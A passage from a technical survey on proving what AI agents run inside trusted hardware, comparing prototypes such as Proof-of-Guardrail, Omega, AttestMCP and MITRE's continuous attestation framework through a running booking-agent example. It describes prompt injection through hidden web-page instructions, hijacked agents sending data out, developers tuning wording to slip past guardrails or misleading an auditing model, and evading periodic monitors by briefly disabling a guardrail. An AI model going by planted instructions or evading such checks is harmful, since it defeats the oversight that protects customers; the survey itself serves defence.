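Sadeghi and Stüble's property-based attestation, also from 2004, relies on a third-party certifier, who examines a program and signs a statement that software with a certain measurement has a certain property. The customer can check the statement without needing the code, but depends on the certifier having examined the program carefully and on being told if someone later finds a flaw.

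PAL\*M, a 2026 framework from Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, extends property attestation to large generative models. Measured software in a confidential VM with a protected GPU carries out an operation on a model, such as training or evaluation, and the attestation covers what the software did. A model service could use this to prove that a model with a particular hash got a given score on a test. The booking agent's customer would then know that the score was real. But a model that scored 98% on a test of hidden instructions would still have failed 2% of it, and attackers write new instructions after seeing the test.

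Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, check an agent's actions instead of its program. Their system for research computing clusters gives each agent a profile of permitted files, network addresses, tools and data volumes, and compares the agent's behavior against it. A hijacked booking agent would violate its profile by contacting an unlisted seller, but not by making a terrible booking with a permitted one. The researchers assume that the defender controls the cluster, so a customer who distrusts the operator would need the monitoring program to run in an attested TEE.

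### An auditor inside the TEE

A developer with secret code can also submit it to an auditor program that runs in a TEE. The developer encrypts the code so that only the auditor can read it. The auditor examines the code and produces a short signed result, such as "every payment call goes through the limit check". The customer never sees the code, but can read the auditor's source and verify the auditor's own attestation report.

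The audit result has to include the digest of the image that the auditor examined, and the running agent's report has to contain the same digest. Without both, the company could have one program audited and run another. If the auditor examined source code, it should also build the image itself, because otherwise it can't know that the image was built from that source. Since settings can disable a guardrail, the result should also specify the settings for which it holds.

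The auditor's method limits what the audit can establish. A program that proves narrow facts about code can be quite reliable, but it will reject whatever it can't analyse. A test suite can show that the guardrail blocked a thousand bad payments, but not that it will block the next one. A language model could answer broader questions about the code, but it can make mistakes, and a dishonest developer could mislead it with comments in the code. The developer could also resubmit slightly different versions until one passed. Publishing the number of attempts would discourage this.

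Secrecy also limits what the auditor can report. The developer will want a short result because a detailed one could reveal the code, but the customer will want enough detail to judge the result. For the booking agent, the best compromise may be to publish the guardrail and have the auditor check only that the secret part of the agent can't pay without it.

### When agents delegate to other agents

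The booking agent might ask a hotel agent from another company to find a room, and the hotel agent might ask a third agent to pay the deposit. Each agent could run in its own TEE and produce a valid report, but Forough and colleagues find no established framework that covers a whole chain, and they list attestation for such chains as an open problem.

The reports are hard to combine because each one is made for a particular verifier. When the booking agent checks the hotel agent, the report contains the booking agent's nonce and belongs to the connection between the two agents. If the booking agent forwards this report, the customer can check the signature and the measurement, but can't tell whether the report is fresh or whether the hotel agent received the request. The customer could instead rely on the booking agent to make these checks, which is reasonable if the measured code contains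 the rules for accepting other agents. But if the rules come from an unmeasured settings file, the operator could add a malicious hotel agent to the approved list without changing the booking agent's report.

The customer also has to trust more parties as each agent is added to the chain. If one agent runs on AMD hardware, another on Intel's and a third on Amazon's, a signing key leaked from any of the three companies could let an impostor join the chain.

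Valid reports don't prevent agents from passing harmful content to each other either. The hotel agent can be running the correct program and still read a web page with a hidden instruction. It could then pass that instruction to the booking agent, which trusts the message because it came from an attested agent. Li and colleagues describe a related case in which one hijacked agent leaves data in a shared folder and another sends it out, though each agent's actions look harmless on their own.

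A property that holds for each agent may not hold for the chain. Suppose the customer's limit is $500 and the booking and deposit agents each have a guardrail that enforces it. The booking agent pays $400 for a flight and the deposit agent pays $400 to the hotel. Both guardrails worked correctly, but the customer has spent $800. Sardar and colleagues argue more generally that a report on an agent's technical state doesn't establish whether the agent has the authority to act, who is responsible for its actions or whether anyone can stop it. The spending limit, at least, is simple to enforce at the payment provider, where all the payments arrive.

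## Prototypes that attest AI agents, and what their tests measured

Since 2025, several research groups have built prototypes that connect hardware attestation reports to AI agents. The prototypes guard against different parties, and some researchers tested much less than they designed.

### A public guardrail around a private agent

Proof-of-Guardrail, the system that Jin and colleagues built, comes closest to what the booking agent's customer wants. It lets a developer keep the agent secret and still prove that a public guardrail checked each answer. It works as follows:

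1. The developer starts a wrapper program in an AWS Nitro Enclave. The wrapper contains the guardrail and its settings, and the enclave's measurement covers both.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. When a customer asks something, the wrapper applies the guardrail to the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs.
4. The wrapper hashes the question and the answer together and requests a new report that contains this hash.
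5. The customer checks Amazon's signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the published wrapper, and recomputes the hash.

The agent can't easily avoid the guardrail, because the only model address it has points to a small server inside the enclave. This server applies the guardrail to everything that passes between the agent and the real model. The researchers tried the system with GPT-5.1 as the model and OpenClaw as the agent. OpenClaw is open source, uses many tools, and can chat on services such as Telegram.

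Their Telegram demonstration is weaker than the design because the hash covers only the answer. In it, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent advises against it. The report shows that the guarded agent gave this advice, but not what the user asked. A dishonest developer of the booking agent could take a genuine report on the answer "Yes, that is within your limit" and attach it to a different question.

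The researchers measured the delay with two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a small model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki is a program that searches the web to check factual claims. The guardrails and the agent's answers took 25 to 38 percent longer in the enclave than outside it. Making a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took 5. The choice of guardrail affected the total time far more than the enclave or the reports did, since Loki took 16 seconds per answer even without an enclave.

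The enclave machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the smallest ordinary machine that could run the agent. An enclave has to hold its whole system in memory, so it needs a larger machine. Over a 30-day month, the enclave machine would cost about $138 and the ordinary one about $7.50, a difference that even a small booking company could probably afford.

### Why a proven guardrail doesn't make an agent safe

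Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise a valid proof as proof of safety, and their own figures show why. On ToxicChat, a set of conversations between people and chatbots, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe content (its recall), and 59% of its alarms were correct (its precision). The usual combined score, F1, is

2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

where 1 would be perfect. A customer could therefore hold a valid proof for every answer from an agent whose guardrail misses nearly half of what it should block. A fixed rule that compares a payment with a limit should do much better than this, but the proof itself doesn't indicate how good the guardrail is.

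A malicious developer can also test different wordings against a public guardrail in private until one gets through, and then give the agent that wording. The researchers suggest that customers accept proofs only for guardrails that the wider community has tested and recommends. This helps, but developers can test wordings against those guardrails too.

The unmeasured agent is a more direct threat to the proof. If it can run commands inside the enclave, it could switch off the guardrail or request a report on text that the guardrail never examined. The measurement would stay the same, because the enclave took it before the agent was loaded. *ClawGuard*, Sahara AI's announcement of the system, therefore makes its assurance conditional on "no arbitrary command execution inside the enclave". Jin and colleagues propose limiting the private part to prompts and other text that can't execute. The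 booking company could accept that restriction if its secret is a prompt, but not if the secret is in its program code.

All model calls in the experiments went to outside services. The calls to Llama Guard went through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to model providers. The measurement therefore covers the code that calls Llama Guard, but not the model itself. If the service substituted another model without disclosing it, as some resellers appear to have done in tests by Zhang and colleagues, the proof would still be valid. The wrapper can check the service's certificate, but this identifies only the service.

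*VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes an identity document for agents that lists the model, the tools and a hash of the agent, and assigns a method of proof to each component. For a remote service, the method could be a TEE that relays the traffic. The relay handles the data in plaintext, so the paper recommends it mainly for public or less sensitive data such as price feeds. The booking agent might use such a relay for hotel prices but not for the customer's card number.

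### What tampering trials can establish

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a user would notice tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100 trials, and the agent's answer in another 100. The checks caught every change.

These results show that the prototype's code does compare the measurement, the signature and the hash. Software can get these checks wrong, as Cocos AI's did when it accepted reports with an empty REPORT_DATA field. But anyone who knows how hashes and signatures work could have predicted the results, and repeating the same kind of change a hundred times adds little.

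*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) illustrates the problem with larger numbers. It presents a way to sign agents' outputs and the record of which agent delegated to which. The tests cover three designs and five classes of attack, with 1,000 trials for each combination, and the software rejected every one. The paper reports a 95% upper bound of 0.38% on the rate at which such an attack could succeed. When no attack succeeds in n trials, the formula behind this bound is

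upper bound = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

By the same formula, 100 trials give a bound of 3.7%, and 10 trials give 28%. However, the bound applies only to more attacks of the same kind, and an attacker doesn't pick methods at random from the researchers' list. For example, in the relay attack on attested TLS, the signature, the measurement and REPORT_DATA are all correct, so none of the three tampering trials resembles it.

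Simulated tampering by a system's own designers is a weak test of its security. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which describes a prototype that records and checks agents' actions, acknowledges that its measurements "confirm the mechanism, not a security property". Stronger evidence would come from outsiders trying to break the system, or from a formal analysis that considers every attack possible within a stated model.

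### Omega: many agents in one confidential VM

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) carried out a formal analysis in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*. Their system, Omega, protects agents from one another and from a cloud operator who controls the hypervisor, network and storage. It does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which extract secrets by observing things such as timing.

The simplest protection would be a separate confidential VM for each agent. In the researchers' measurements, such a VM took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 on one machine. Omega instead puts many agents in one confidential VM and separates them with a feature of AMD's processors called VM privilege levels:

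- Level 0, the most privileged, holds a small monitor that manages access to memory.
- Level 1 holds the orchestrator, which starts the agents and checks what they do.
- Level 2 holds the agents and the language model, which uses an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode.

The processor prevents software at one level from reading the memory of a more privileged level, so a compromised agent shouldn't be able to alter the orchestrator. The orchestrator also isolates the agents at level 2 from one another by giving each its own address space.

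Omega covers much more of the agent than Proof-of-Guardrail does. Its reports include hashes of the agent's code, the model, the policy, the input and the result. Hashing all of this for every task would be slow, so Omega uses a method called differential attestation. At first contact, the customer checks a full report on the confidential VM and its GPU. After that, Omega reuses the hashes of unchanged parts and computes new ones only for the customer's request and the result.

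The researchers measured 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent and about 0.2 for one task's input and output. Attestation for ten tasks would therefore take about 257 seconds if done in full each time, and about 27.5 seconds with differential attestation. Because differential attestation reuses old hashes, it gives no new evidence about whether the agent has changed in memory since Omega loaded it. Getting that evidence would require repeated checks while the agent runs.

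The researchers used Tamarin, a program similar to ProVerif, to prove that when a customer accepts a report, a genuine copy of Omega computed the result with the requested agent, model and policy. The proof assumes that the hardware reports are sound and that nobody can interfere with the connection to the registry where Omega gets its agents. This is much better evidence than a tampering trial, but it covers only the protocol's design, and the program could still contain mistakes.

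The prototype also lacked two of Omega's main protections when the researchers tested it. It didn't separate software by privilege level, and it didn't use trusted boot, the series of measurements that links the hardware report to software loaded later. The researchers timed a single switch between privilege levels and estimated that the separation would add at most 0.03% to a task's running time. That estimate seems plausible, but it doesn't show that the separation works, and nobody has tested the separation by attacking it.

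Without these protections, an agent started in about 0.1 seconds, 181 times faster than an agent in its own confidential VM and 3.3 times slower than one in a container. On a benchmark of web tasks, each step took 5% to 20% less time than with one confidential VM per agent. Steps took 36% more time on average than with ordinary containers, excluding the time to compute hashes.

Omega's orchestrator checks each tool call against a policy, which can restrict the tool, its arguments and the number of calls. For example, the booking agent's customer could allow one payment of up to $500 per request. The researchers tested policies against five kinds of attack that used planted text to misdirect the agent, such as by telling it to buy two guitars when the user wanted one. The attacks succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of attempts without a policy and in none with one, although for one kind of attack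 this relies on the user refusing to confirm the action.

The researchers designed the attacks and wrote a policy to match each one, so the score of zero shows that Omega enforces its rules, but not that a developer would have thought of the right rule beforehand. The policies also didn't fully restore the models' ability to choose the right tool. The best of three models chose correctly in 99% of tasks normally, 71.2% when the planted text was present, and 81% when the policy was also applied.

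### Separate machines on the user's own device

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite arrangement, with the agent program, the model and each outside application in separate confidential VMs. The system runs on a user's device, such as a phone. Each component's adversaries are the device's operating system and the companies that supplied the other components.

Each VM starts from a public image and sends a report to the company that owns the component. After checking the report, the company sends the VM the secret part, such as the model or the system prompt. This would protect the booking company's prompt from the software on the customer's phone. The customer would learn nothing about the guardrail, because the reports go to the companies.

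The design relies on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which no commercial hardware supported when the researchers tested the design. They used an open-source imitation of the architecture on a small development board and measured less than 5.15% overhead compared with ordinary processes. They describe this as an approximation of what future hardware might do.

### AttestMCP and the connection to tools

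An agent running in a secure TEE can still use a bad tool. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes that an agent with a valid hardware report can silently acquire new tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Agents reach each tool through a program called an MCP server, which declares its capabilities when it connects, and the protocol provides no way to verify them.

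*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes an extension called AttestMCP. An authority, such as the company behind the agent software, signs a certificate that lists what a server may do. Despite its name, AttestMCP doesn't use hardware reports. It also authenticates every message, marks requests from a server so that nobody mistakes them for the user's, and asks the user before data passes from one server to another.

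The sample certificate names the server and its permitted capabilities but includes no hash of its code. If the booking agent's hotel tool had such a certificate, its owner could replace the tool's code without invalidating the certificate. AttestMCP could stop the tool from sending its own prompts to the model without permission, but not from returning a false price.

Maloyan and Namiot implemented AttestMCP, an extension to MCP, in the client software and ran 847 attack scenarios with five servers and three models that are now old. The adversary controlled one server or planted text in data that a server retrieved. The attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with plain MCP, 12.4% with AttestMCP, and 26.4% when the same tools were used without MCP. The extension added 8.3 milliseconds to a message when it had to check a new certificate and 2.4 milliseconds when it didn't, which is negligible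 next to a model call.

The biggest improvement was against attacks that spread from one server to another, whose success rate fell from 61.3% to 8.7%. That figure is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper. Forbidding all data flow between servers also gave an attack success rate of 8.7%, but agents then completed only 61.8% of their ordinary tasks, down from 94.2%. Under AttestMCP's default, which asks the user about each flow, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of ordinary tasks. The 8.7% in the main result may therefore reflect a stricter setting than most users would tolerate.

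Maloyan and Namiot assumed that users read each permission request carefully, but concede that real users may click "Allow" out of habit. They also did not try to bypass AttestMCP. The 12.4% success rate is therefore for attackers who haven't adapted to the defence, and an attacker who had studied it would probably do better.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a similar scheme in which each server publishes a signed document about itself, and the agent's software checks the document before connecting. The designers' own 48 tests cover every check in the specification. But public MCP servers don't publish such documents yet, so for now the software relies on a locally signed manifest. If the operator signs that manifest, the customer still has to trust the operator.

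### Attestable audits

The auditor program inside a TEE that the previous section described also exists as a prototype, though for models rather than whole agents. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) consider a model provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. The provider wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the provider can't train the model on them. Neither trusts the owner of the machine that runs the audit.

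The protocol has three steps:

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, a program in the TEE makes a smaller version with less precise numbers and signs a statement linking the two versions' hashes.
2. A fresh TEE loads the model, the audit code and the test questions, runs the audit, and publishes the score in a signed statement with the hashes of all three.
3. Another TEE runs the audited model for users. It attaches a statement to each answer that links the model, its score, the question and the answer.

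The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, so everyone who relies on it has to trust Amazon. The researchers tested a reduced version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On a general knowledge test, the reduced model got 51.4% right, against 58.9% for the unreduced model on an ordinary GPU. Their rates of toxic replies on another test were 2.4% and 2.6% respectively, a difference of one reply in 500. A provider could use the first step to present an audit of the reduced model as a valid approximation for the full one, but the gap in knowledge scores suggests that users should be careful about accepting this.

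Nitro Enclaves can't use a GPU, so the prototype produced only 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its own prices suggest the real figure is higher.

| Where the model ran | Price per 100,000 tokens | Compared with the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, no TEE | $0.12 | 1 |
| Ordinary processor, no TEE | $2.61 | about 22 times |
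| Ordinary processor, in the enclave | $5.80 | about 48 times |

The enclave therefore caused roughly a twofold overhead, and the lack of a GPU accounts for the rest. The researchers expected that confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. Omega's results suggest it could be even lower, since the H100's confidential mode reduced the model's output by less than 3%.

Schnabl and colleagues measured cost and benchmark scores but ran no attacks, so the argument that the system is secure rests on its design. The audit also covers only the model, so the booking agent's model could score very well while the program around it sent payments to the wrong hotel.

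### Records of what the agent did

A customer who finds a strange charge on a card needs evidence about one particular action. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) starts from a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. The agent's software writes this record, so an operator who had swapped the model could still produce a validly signed one. Sokolov proposes a hardware-signed report that contains a hash of the outcome, a fresh random number and a measurement of the model.

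A reviewer would then reach separate verdicts on authorisation and the platform. For example, a record showing that the customer approved a $400 payment would raise no suspicion by itself. But if the model's measurement is wrong, the verdict is "authorised" for the payment and "contested" for the platform.

Sokolov's work is mostly a design. Sokolov ran four cases on a software imitation of a security chip, with an invented record, a simplified verifier and a placeholder for the model's hash. The verifier accepted the good case, detected a changed placeholder, and rejected both an old report and a forged outcome. The trial shows that the parts work together, but Sokolov says it offers no hardware guarantee. Even a finished version would not let a reviewer reproduce the agent's work, because a language model's output is usually partly random and may differ the next time.

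Bicakci applies a similar idea to grant proposals that a language model helps to assess, and this too is only a design. The signed record would link the applicant's original file, a cleaned-up text, the model with its scoring rules, and the result. The cleaning is meant to remove hidden instructions and note anything suspicious, but it happens outside the TEE. An auditor would have to repeat it to be sure that the agency hadn't also removed text that supported the application.

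Records without hardware reports take much less time. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), all the checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop. ATI's log reveals any change to an entry, but not the deletion of the latest entries, because nothing records how long the log should be. An operator could therefore hide the booking agent's last payment. Omega's design addresses this problem for an agent's stored memory by numbering entries with a counter that the operator can't turn back.

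### What each system covers and costs

| System | What exists | Measured or certified | Not covered | Adversary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Working prototype | Wrapper, guardrail code and settings, each answer | Private agent, remote models | Developer who skips the guardrail | 25–38% more time, 18.5 times the machine price |
| Omega | Prototype without privilege levels or trusted boot | Platform, GPU, agent, model, policy, input, result | Changes in memory after loading | Cloud operator, other agents | 36% more time per step than containers |
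| AgenTEE | Prototype on a development board | Public starting image of each VM | Secret parts that arrive later | Device's operating system, other suppliers | Under 5.15% more time |
| AttestMCP | Working prototype, no TEE | A tool server's identity and permissions | The server's code and answers | Malicious server, planted text | 2.4–8.3 ms per message |
| Attestable audits | Working prototype | Model, audit code, test questions, score | Program and tools around the model | Provider, auditor, machine's owner | About 48 times the GPU price |
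| Sokolov's action records | Design with an emulated trial | Start-up state, placeholder for the model, outcome | A real model or agent | Operator who swaps the model | No figures |

The attestation times are not directly comparable because each group timed something different. Proof-of-Guardrail's 98 milliseconds is the time to produce one report on a machine without a GPU. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for AI workloads on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H200 GPU, takes about 1.18 seconds, including the wait for the verifier's result. Omega's 8.3 seconds covers a similar combination of processor and GPU from other product lines.

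A booking company that checked the platform once per session could accept any of these delays. Its main expense would probably be the machine, especially if it wanted the report to cover the model. It would then have to replace its remote model service with a rented confidential GPU or with a service that offers reports on the model it runs.

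## Checking the agent after it has started

The booking agent's confidential VM could produce a valid attestation report at 9 a.m. By noon, the agent might have installed a package for reading PDF tickets, connected to a new tool, saved notes to its memory and read several dozen hotel pages. A report requested then would contain a fresh nonce but the same launch measurement, because the processor fixed that measurement before the agent started. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) describes this gap for confidential VMs in general. Software inside the VM can load kernel modules, start services and run new code after launch, so the launch evidence doesn't guarantee anything about the VM's current state.

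### Three ways an agent can change

Suppose someone misuses the customer's card that afternoon. It could have happened in three quite different ways:

- New code on disk: the ticket package contains a program that copies card numbers.
- Altered code in memory: an attacker exploits a bug in the running agent and overwrites the guardrail's instructions so that it approves every payment. The guardrail's file on disk stays the same.
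- Unaltered code steered by hostile text: a hotel page contains a hidden instruction to book the most expensive suite, and the agent obeys it.

| Check | New code on disk | Altered code in memory | Hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | No | No | No |
| Hashing files as programs open them | Yes, if the rules cover that kind of file | No | No |
| Run-time register | Yes, if measured software records it | No | No |
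| Inspecting memory | Only once the code is in memory | Yes, in the parts inspected | No |
| Watching the agent's actions | If the code does something forbidden | If the code does something forbidden | If the agent does something forbidden |

No integrity check can detect the hostile page, because nothing that has a reference value has changed. Forough and colleagues explain that an ordinary web service keeps its logic in code, separate from the data it processes. In an agent, the model decides what to do next from the text it has just read, so a document can redirect the agent without changing the code or getting past a password. The company could hash every page the agent reads, but the hash would differ for every harmless page too, and nobody can compute a reference value for a page that a hotel hasn't written yet. The agent's memory file has the same problem, because its hash changes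 whether the new entry is a useful note about the customer's seat preference or a planted instruction.

### Hashing files as programs open them

New code on disk is the easiest change to detect. The Linux kernel includes a feature for this called the Integrity Measurement Architecture, or IMA. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, it works like this:

1. When a program opens or runs a file, the kernel compares the file and the type of access with a list of rules.
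2. If a rule applies, the kernel hashes the file's contents.
3. The kernel adds the hash to a log and extends it into a register of the machine's TPM (a security chip), unless it has already recorded that hash.
4. When a verifier asks, the TPM signs the register's value, and the verifier recalculates the value from the log.

The log begins with a hash of the registers that cover start-up, so it continues the record from where the boot measurements end.

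A confidential VM can use a virtual TPM instead of a physical one. In *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023), the open-source verifier Keylime sends the VM a nonce and gets back the signed register values, the boot log and the IMA log. During registration, the VM supplies an AMD attestation report in place of the certificate a physical TPM would have. This report ties the later signatures to the hardware.

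If the rules cover the card-copying program, its hash enters the log before the program first runs, and the program can't remove it. The verifier then finds an unknown hash and has to determine whether it belongs to an attack or an update. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a study of Keylime and IMA in which unexpected system updates caused false alarms. The same study found five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection. An agent that installs its own packages would probably cause many more false alarms than a server updated once a month.

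IMA can also refuse to open a file without a valid signature. This would block the malicious package, along with every useful package the company hadn't signed. That suits an agent with a fixed set of tools but not one that is supposed to find its own.

Many agents are written in Python or JavaScript. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification from the US non-profit MITRE, warns that IMA works best on compiled programs and may miss scripts loaded while the agent runs. A rule that covers every file the agent reads would catch more scripts but fill the log with ordinary data. If the model writes a few lines of Python and passes them straight to the interpreter, IMA has no file to hash.

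According to the Linux-IMA Wiki, if a file changes after IMA has measured it, IMA measures it again before its next use, but only if the filesystem tracks file versions. IMA also logs a violation when a program opens a file for writing while another is reading it, because the recorded hash may no longer be right. IMA doesn't detect changes to a file's copy in memory.

### Recording events in run-time registers

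IMA records files, but the booking company may care more about events, such as the agent adding a tool or changing its system prompt. The program around the model could log each event and extend the event's hash into a run-time register, as Omega does with a virtual TPM when it loads an agent's parts. In *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), three of Intel TDX's four run-time registers help verify the operating system, leaving one for everything else.

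After the booking agent installs an extra package, its register will not match the company's reference value again, even if the agent later deletes the package. The verifier then has to judge each entry in the log. The company could avoid much of this work by starting a fresh copy of the agent for each customer, though the agent would lose anything it hadn't saved elsewhere.

A simpler approach is to check the important parts again just before each use. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, a monitor compares the model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt with values recorded at setup, and refuses to run the agent if any differ. This would catch a tool replaced overnight. But the design is a simulation in which the check runs in the same process as the rest of the software, so an attacker who controlled that process would control the check too. The check also produces no signed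 report. The monitor doesn't recheck agents that the request reaches later, so a hotel agent from another company could have changed without anyone noticing.

### Inspecting memory

Altered code in memory requires a different kind of check. Mao and Chang write that Linux commonly makes memory executable when it starts a program, when a program loads a library, and when a program asks to run code from memory that it previously used for data. Programs and libraries normally come from files that the kernel can hash, but code that an attacker writes directly into memory doesn't come from a file. Neither does the code that JavaScript engines generate for speed, so a rule against all code that doesn't come from a file would break many agents.

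Mao and Chang's prototype, PS-UIE, moves the checking out of reach of the VM's operating system. It uses AMD's privilege levels, which Omega's design also uses to separate agents from their monitor. The VM's kernel intercepts each covered attempt to make a file's contents executable and sends a request to a checker at the most privileged level. The checker hashes the contents, compares the hash with an approved list and allows or refuses the attempt. It keeps its own log, which a virtual TPM protects. An attacker who takes over the kernel therefore can't rewrite the checker's decisions. But the code that intercepts each attempt still runs in the kernel, so the checker depends on the kernel to send the requests.

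The kernel is a valuable target because every other program relies on it. It keeps a table with the addresses of the functions that programs use for tasks such as opening files and sending data. A rootkit, which is malicious software that hides inside the kernel, can change an address in this table so that anyone who opens the guardrail's file gets a clean copy while the agent runs a different one. Spina and colleagues propose hashing this table regularly and comparing the loaded kernel modules with an approved list. They acknowledge that an attacker could instead redirect a function with the kernel's own tracing features, which leaves the table and the list unchanged. A monitor should therefore check for active redirections too, or its documentation should state that it doesn't.

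A monitor could check a compiled guardrail in a similar way, because its instructions shouldn't change while it runs. A Python guardrail is harder to check, since the interpreter stores the program among its ordinary data. All these methods are weak at detecting changes to data. For example, an attacker could raise the spending limit in memory from $500 to $50,000 without changing any code. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) gives the similar example of changing a flag that marks a user as an administrator, and acknowledges that this triggers none of the framework's kernel or behaviour signals.

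A memory check is also only as reliable as the software that performs it, so a clean result for the guardrail is weak evidence if the kernel that read the guardrail's memory was compromised. In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) argue that an attacker can manipulate an attestation that covers only a few components, and that reliable attestation needs several layers of evidence.

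### How long a change can go unseen

A verifier can repeat any of these checks on a schedule. If the interval between checks is T and each check takes time d to produce a result, then for a change that lasts:

longest delay before detection = T + d

average delay = T/2 + d

Spina and colleagues recommend a default interval of 60 seconds between checks. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal for detecting cheats in Linux games, reports check times from a desktop computer with about 8,000 entries in its IMA log. The first check took 15 seconds, mostly to read and process the log. Later checks reused that work and took about 3 seconds each. With a 60-second interval and 3-second checks, the verifier would detect a change after 33 seconds on average and 63 seconds at worst. Checking every second would be impractical at that speed.

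An attacker can also undo a change before the next check. If a change to memory lasts for a time L that is shorter than T, and the attacker doesn't know when the checks happen, then

chance of detection = L/T

An attacker who disables the guardrail for 3 seconds, makes one payment and restores the guardrail has a 5% chance of being caught by a check every 60 seconds. An attacker who can predict the schedule can avoid every check, so the verifier should vary the timing. IMA and run-time registers keep a record of the change even after the attacker undoes it, so the verifier will find it at the next check, although the payment will already have gone through.

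The attacker might also block the reports. Spina and colleagues recommend treating a machine as untrusted after it has been silent for two intervals, which is 120 seconds by default. They also suggest that a machine's credentials for other services last no longer than two or three intervals. Suppose the agent receives a three-minute credential just after passing a check, and an attacker takes over one second later. The next check fails at 60 seconds, but any service that doesn't learn of the failure could accept the credential for another two minutes.

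A card payment takes a few seconds, so a check every minute can limit the number of fraudulent payments but can't reliably stop the first one. The framework also provides for checks on demand, so the payment provider could request one before each payment. This would reduce the unchecked period to the time between that check and the payment.

### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

MITRE's framework includes most of these techniques. MITRE (2026) released it for public review on 16 July 2026, with comments due by the end of August. It is a specification, so it provides no detection rates or figures for runtime overhead. MITRE lists an open-source implementation as future work, along with, in the annex on threats, testing the defences on such an implementation.

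Fr0ntierX and Invary helped write the framework, and the University of Kansas also collaborated. According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, Fr0ntierX develops a confidential computing platform and Invary provides technology that checks the kernel while it runs. Invary's *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era* already advertises the company's product as implementing the framework's third layer. A company that sells kernel checks therefore helped decide that the highest level of assurance requires them, though the checks may well be worth having.

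The framework divides the evidence into three layers:

- The platform layer covers the hardware, firmware and debug setting, much like an ordinary attestation report.
- The image layer covers the container digests, signatures and files that the machine has loaded.
- The runtime layer has one part for the kernel and another for applications. The application part compares new processes, network connections and patterns of system calls with what the operator expects.

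Each layer produces a verdict, and a fixed matrix combines these into one result. The examples below apply the matrix to the booking agent.

| What happens | Platform | Image | Kernel | Application | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The firmware is too old | Fail | Any | Any | Any | Fail |
| The container has an unapproved digest | Any | Fail | Any | Any | Fail |
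| A rootkit changes the kernel's function table | Pass | Pass | Fail | Any | Fail |
| The agent contacts a forbidden address | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The same, while the monitor is still learning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Alert | Alert |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent book the dearest suite at a permitted hotel | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A failure ends trust immediately, and Spina and colleagues recommend replacing the machine instead of repairing it. An alert only notifies the operator, and the agent keeps its access. Alerting alone is reasonable while the operator is learning what normal behaviour looks like, but an operator who never leaves learning mode would never block anything at the application level.

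A program inside or next to the TEE makes the comparison and publishes only a signed verdict. This keeps private data inside and avoids sending gigabytes of kernel memory across the network. The customer sees the current status but not the evidence behind it, and so has to trust the program and its rules. Spina and colleagues recommend including a hash of the rules in the image layer, because a badly configured program could sign false passes. They also require that the platform vendor's reference values for the kernel and monitoring software override the application operator's, so that a dishonest employee of the booking company couldn't approve a modified kernel.

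The controls for AI workloads extend the same layers. Hashing a model's weights at start-up can be slow, since the file may exceed 100 gigabytes. The framework instead uses authenticated encryption, which detects changes to the file when the machine decrypts it. This shows that the file is the one that somebody with the key encrypted, so the verifier still needs the recorded digest to know which model it is. Other controls cover:

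- a signature on the model's weights, tokenizer and settings
- a hash of the guardrail's configuration when it loads, for which the framework recommends keeping the rules in separate files
- a signed list of the databases and documents that the model may consult, which a network monitor enforces.

The last control would suit an agent that searches one company's files much better than it would suit a booking agent that has to visit thousands of hotel sites. For changes in the model's answers over time, the framework provides only a place to connect an outside monitoring service and doesn't yet define what data the service should supply. Attestation between agents is also future work. Spina and colleagues put prompt injection outside the scope of infrastructure attestation, and they acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the expected pattern of behaviour won't trigger the application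 checks.

### AEGIS and the attestation of behaviour

Li and colleagues start from the case that MITRE leaves out. Their system, AEGIS, is meant for supercomputers, where an agent runs with a scientist's own permissions. An agent hijacked by a hidden instruction has valid credentials and the right code, and it can send data out through its normal encrypted connection to the model. AEGIS tries to catch it by what it does:

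1. Before the job starts, someone defines a profile of permitted behaviour. The scientist can write it, start from a template, or have a language model infer it from the task.
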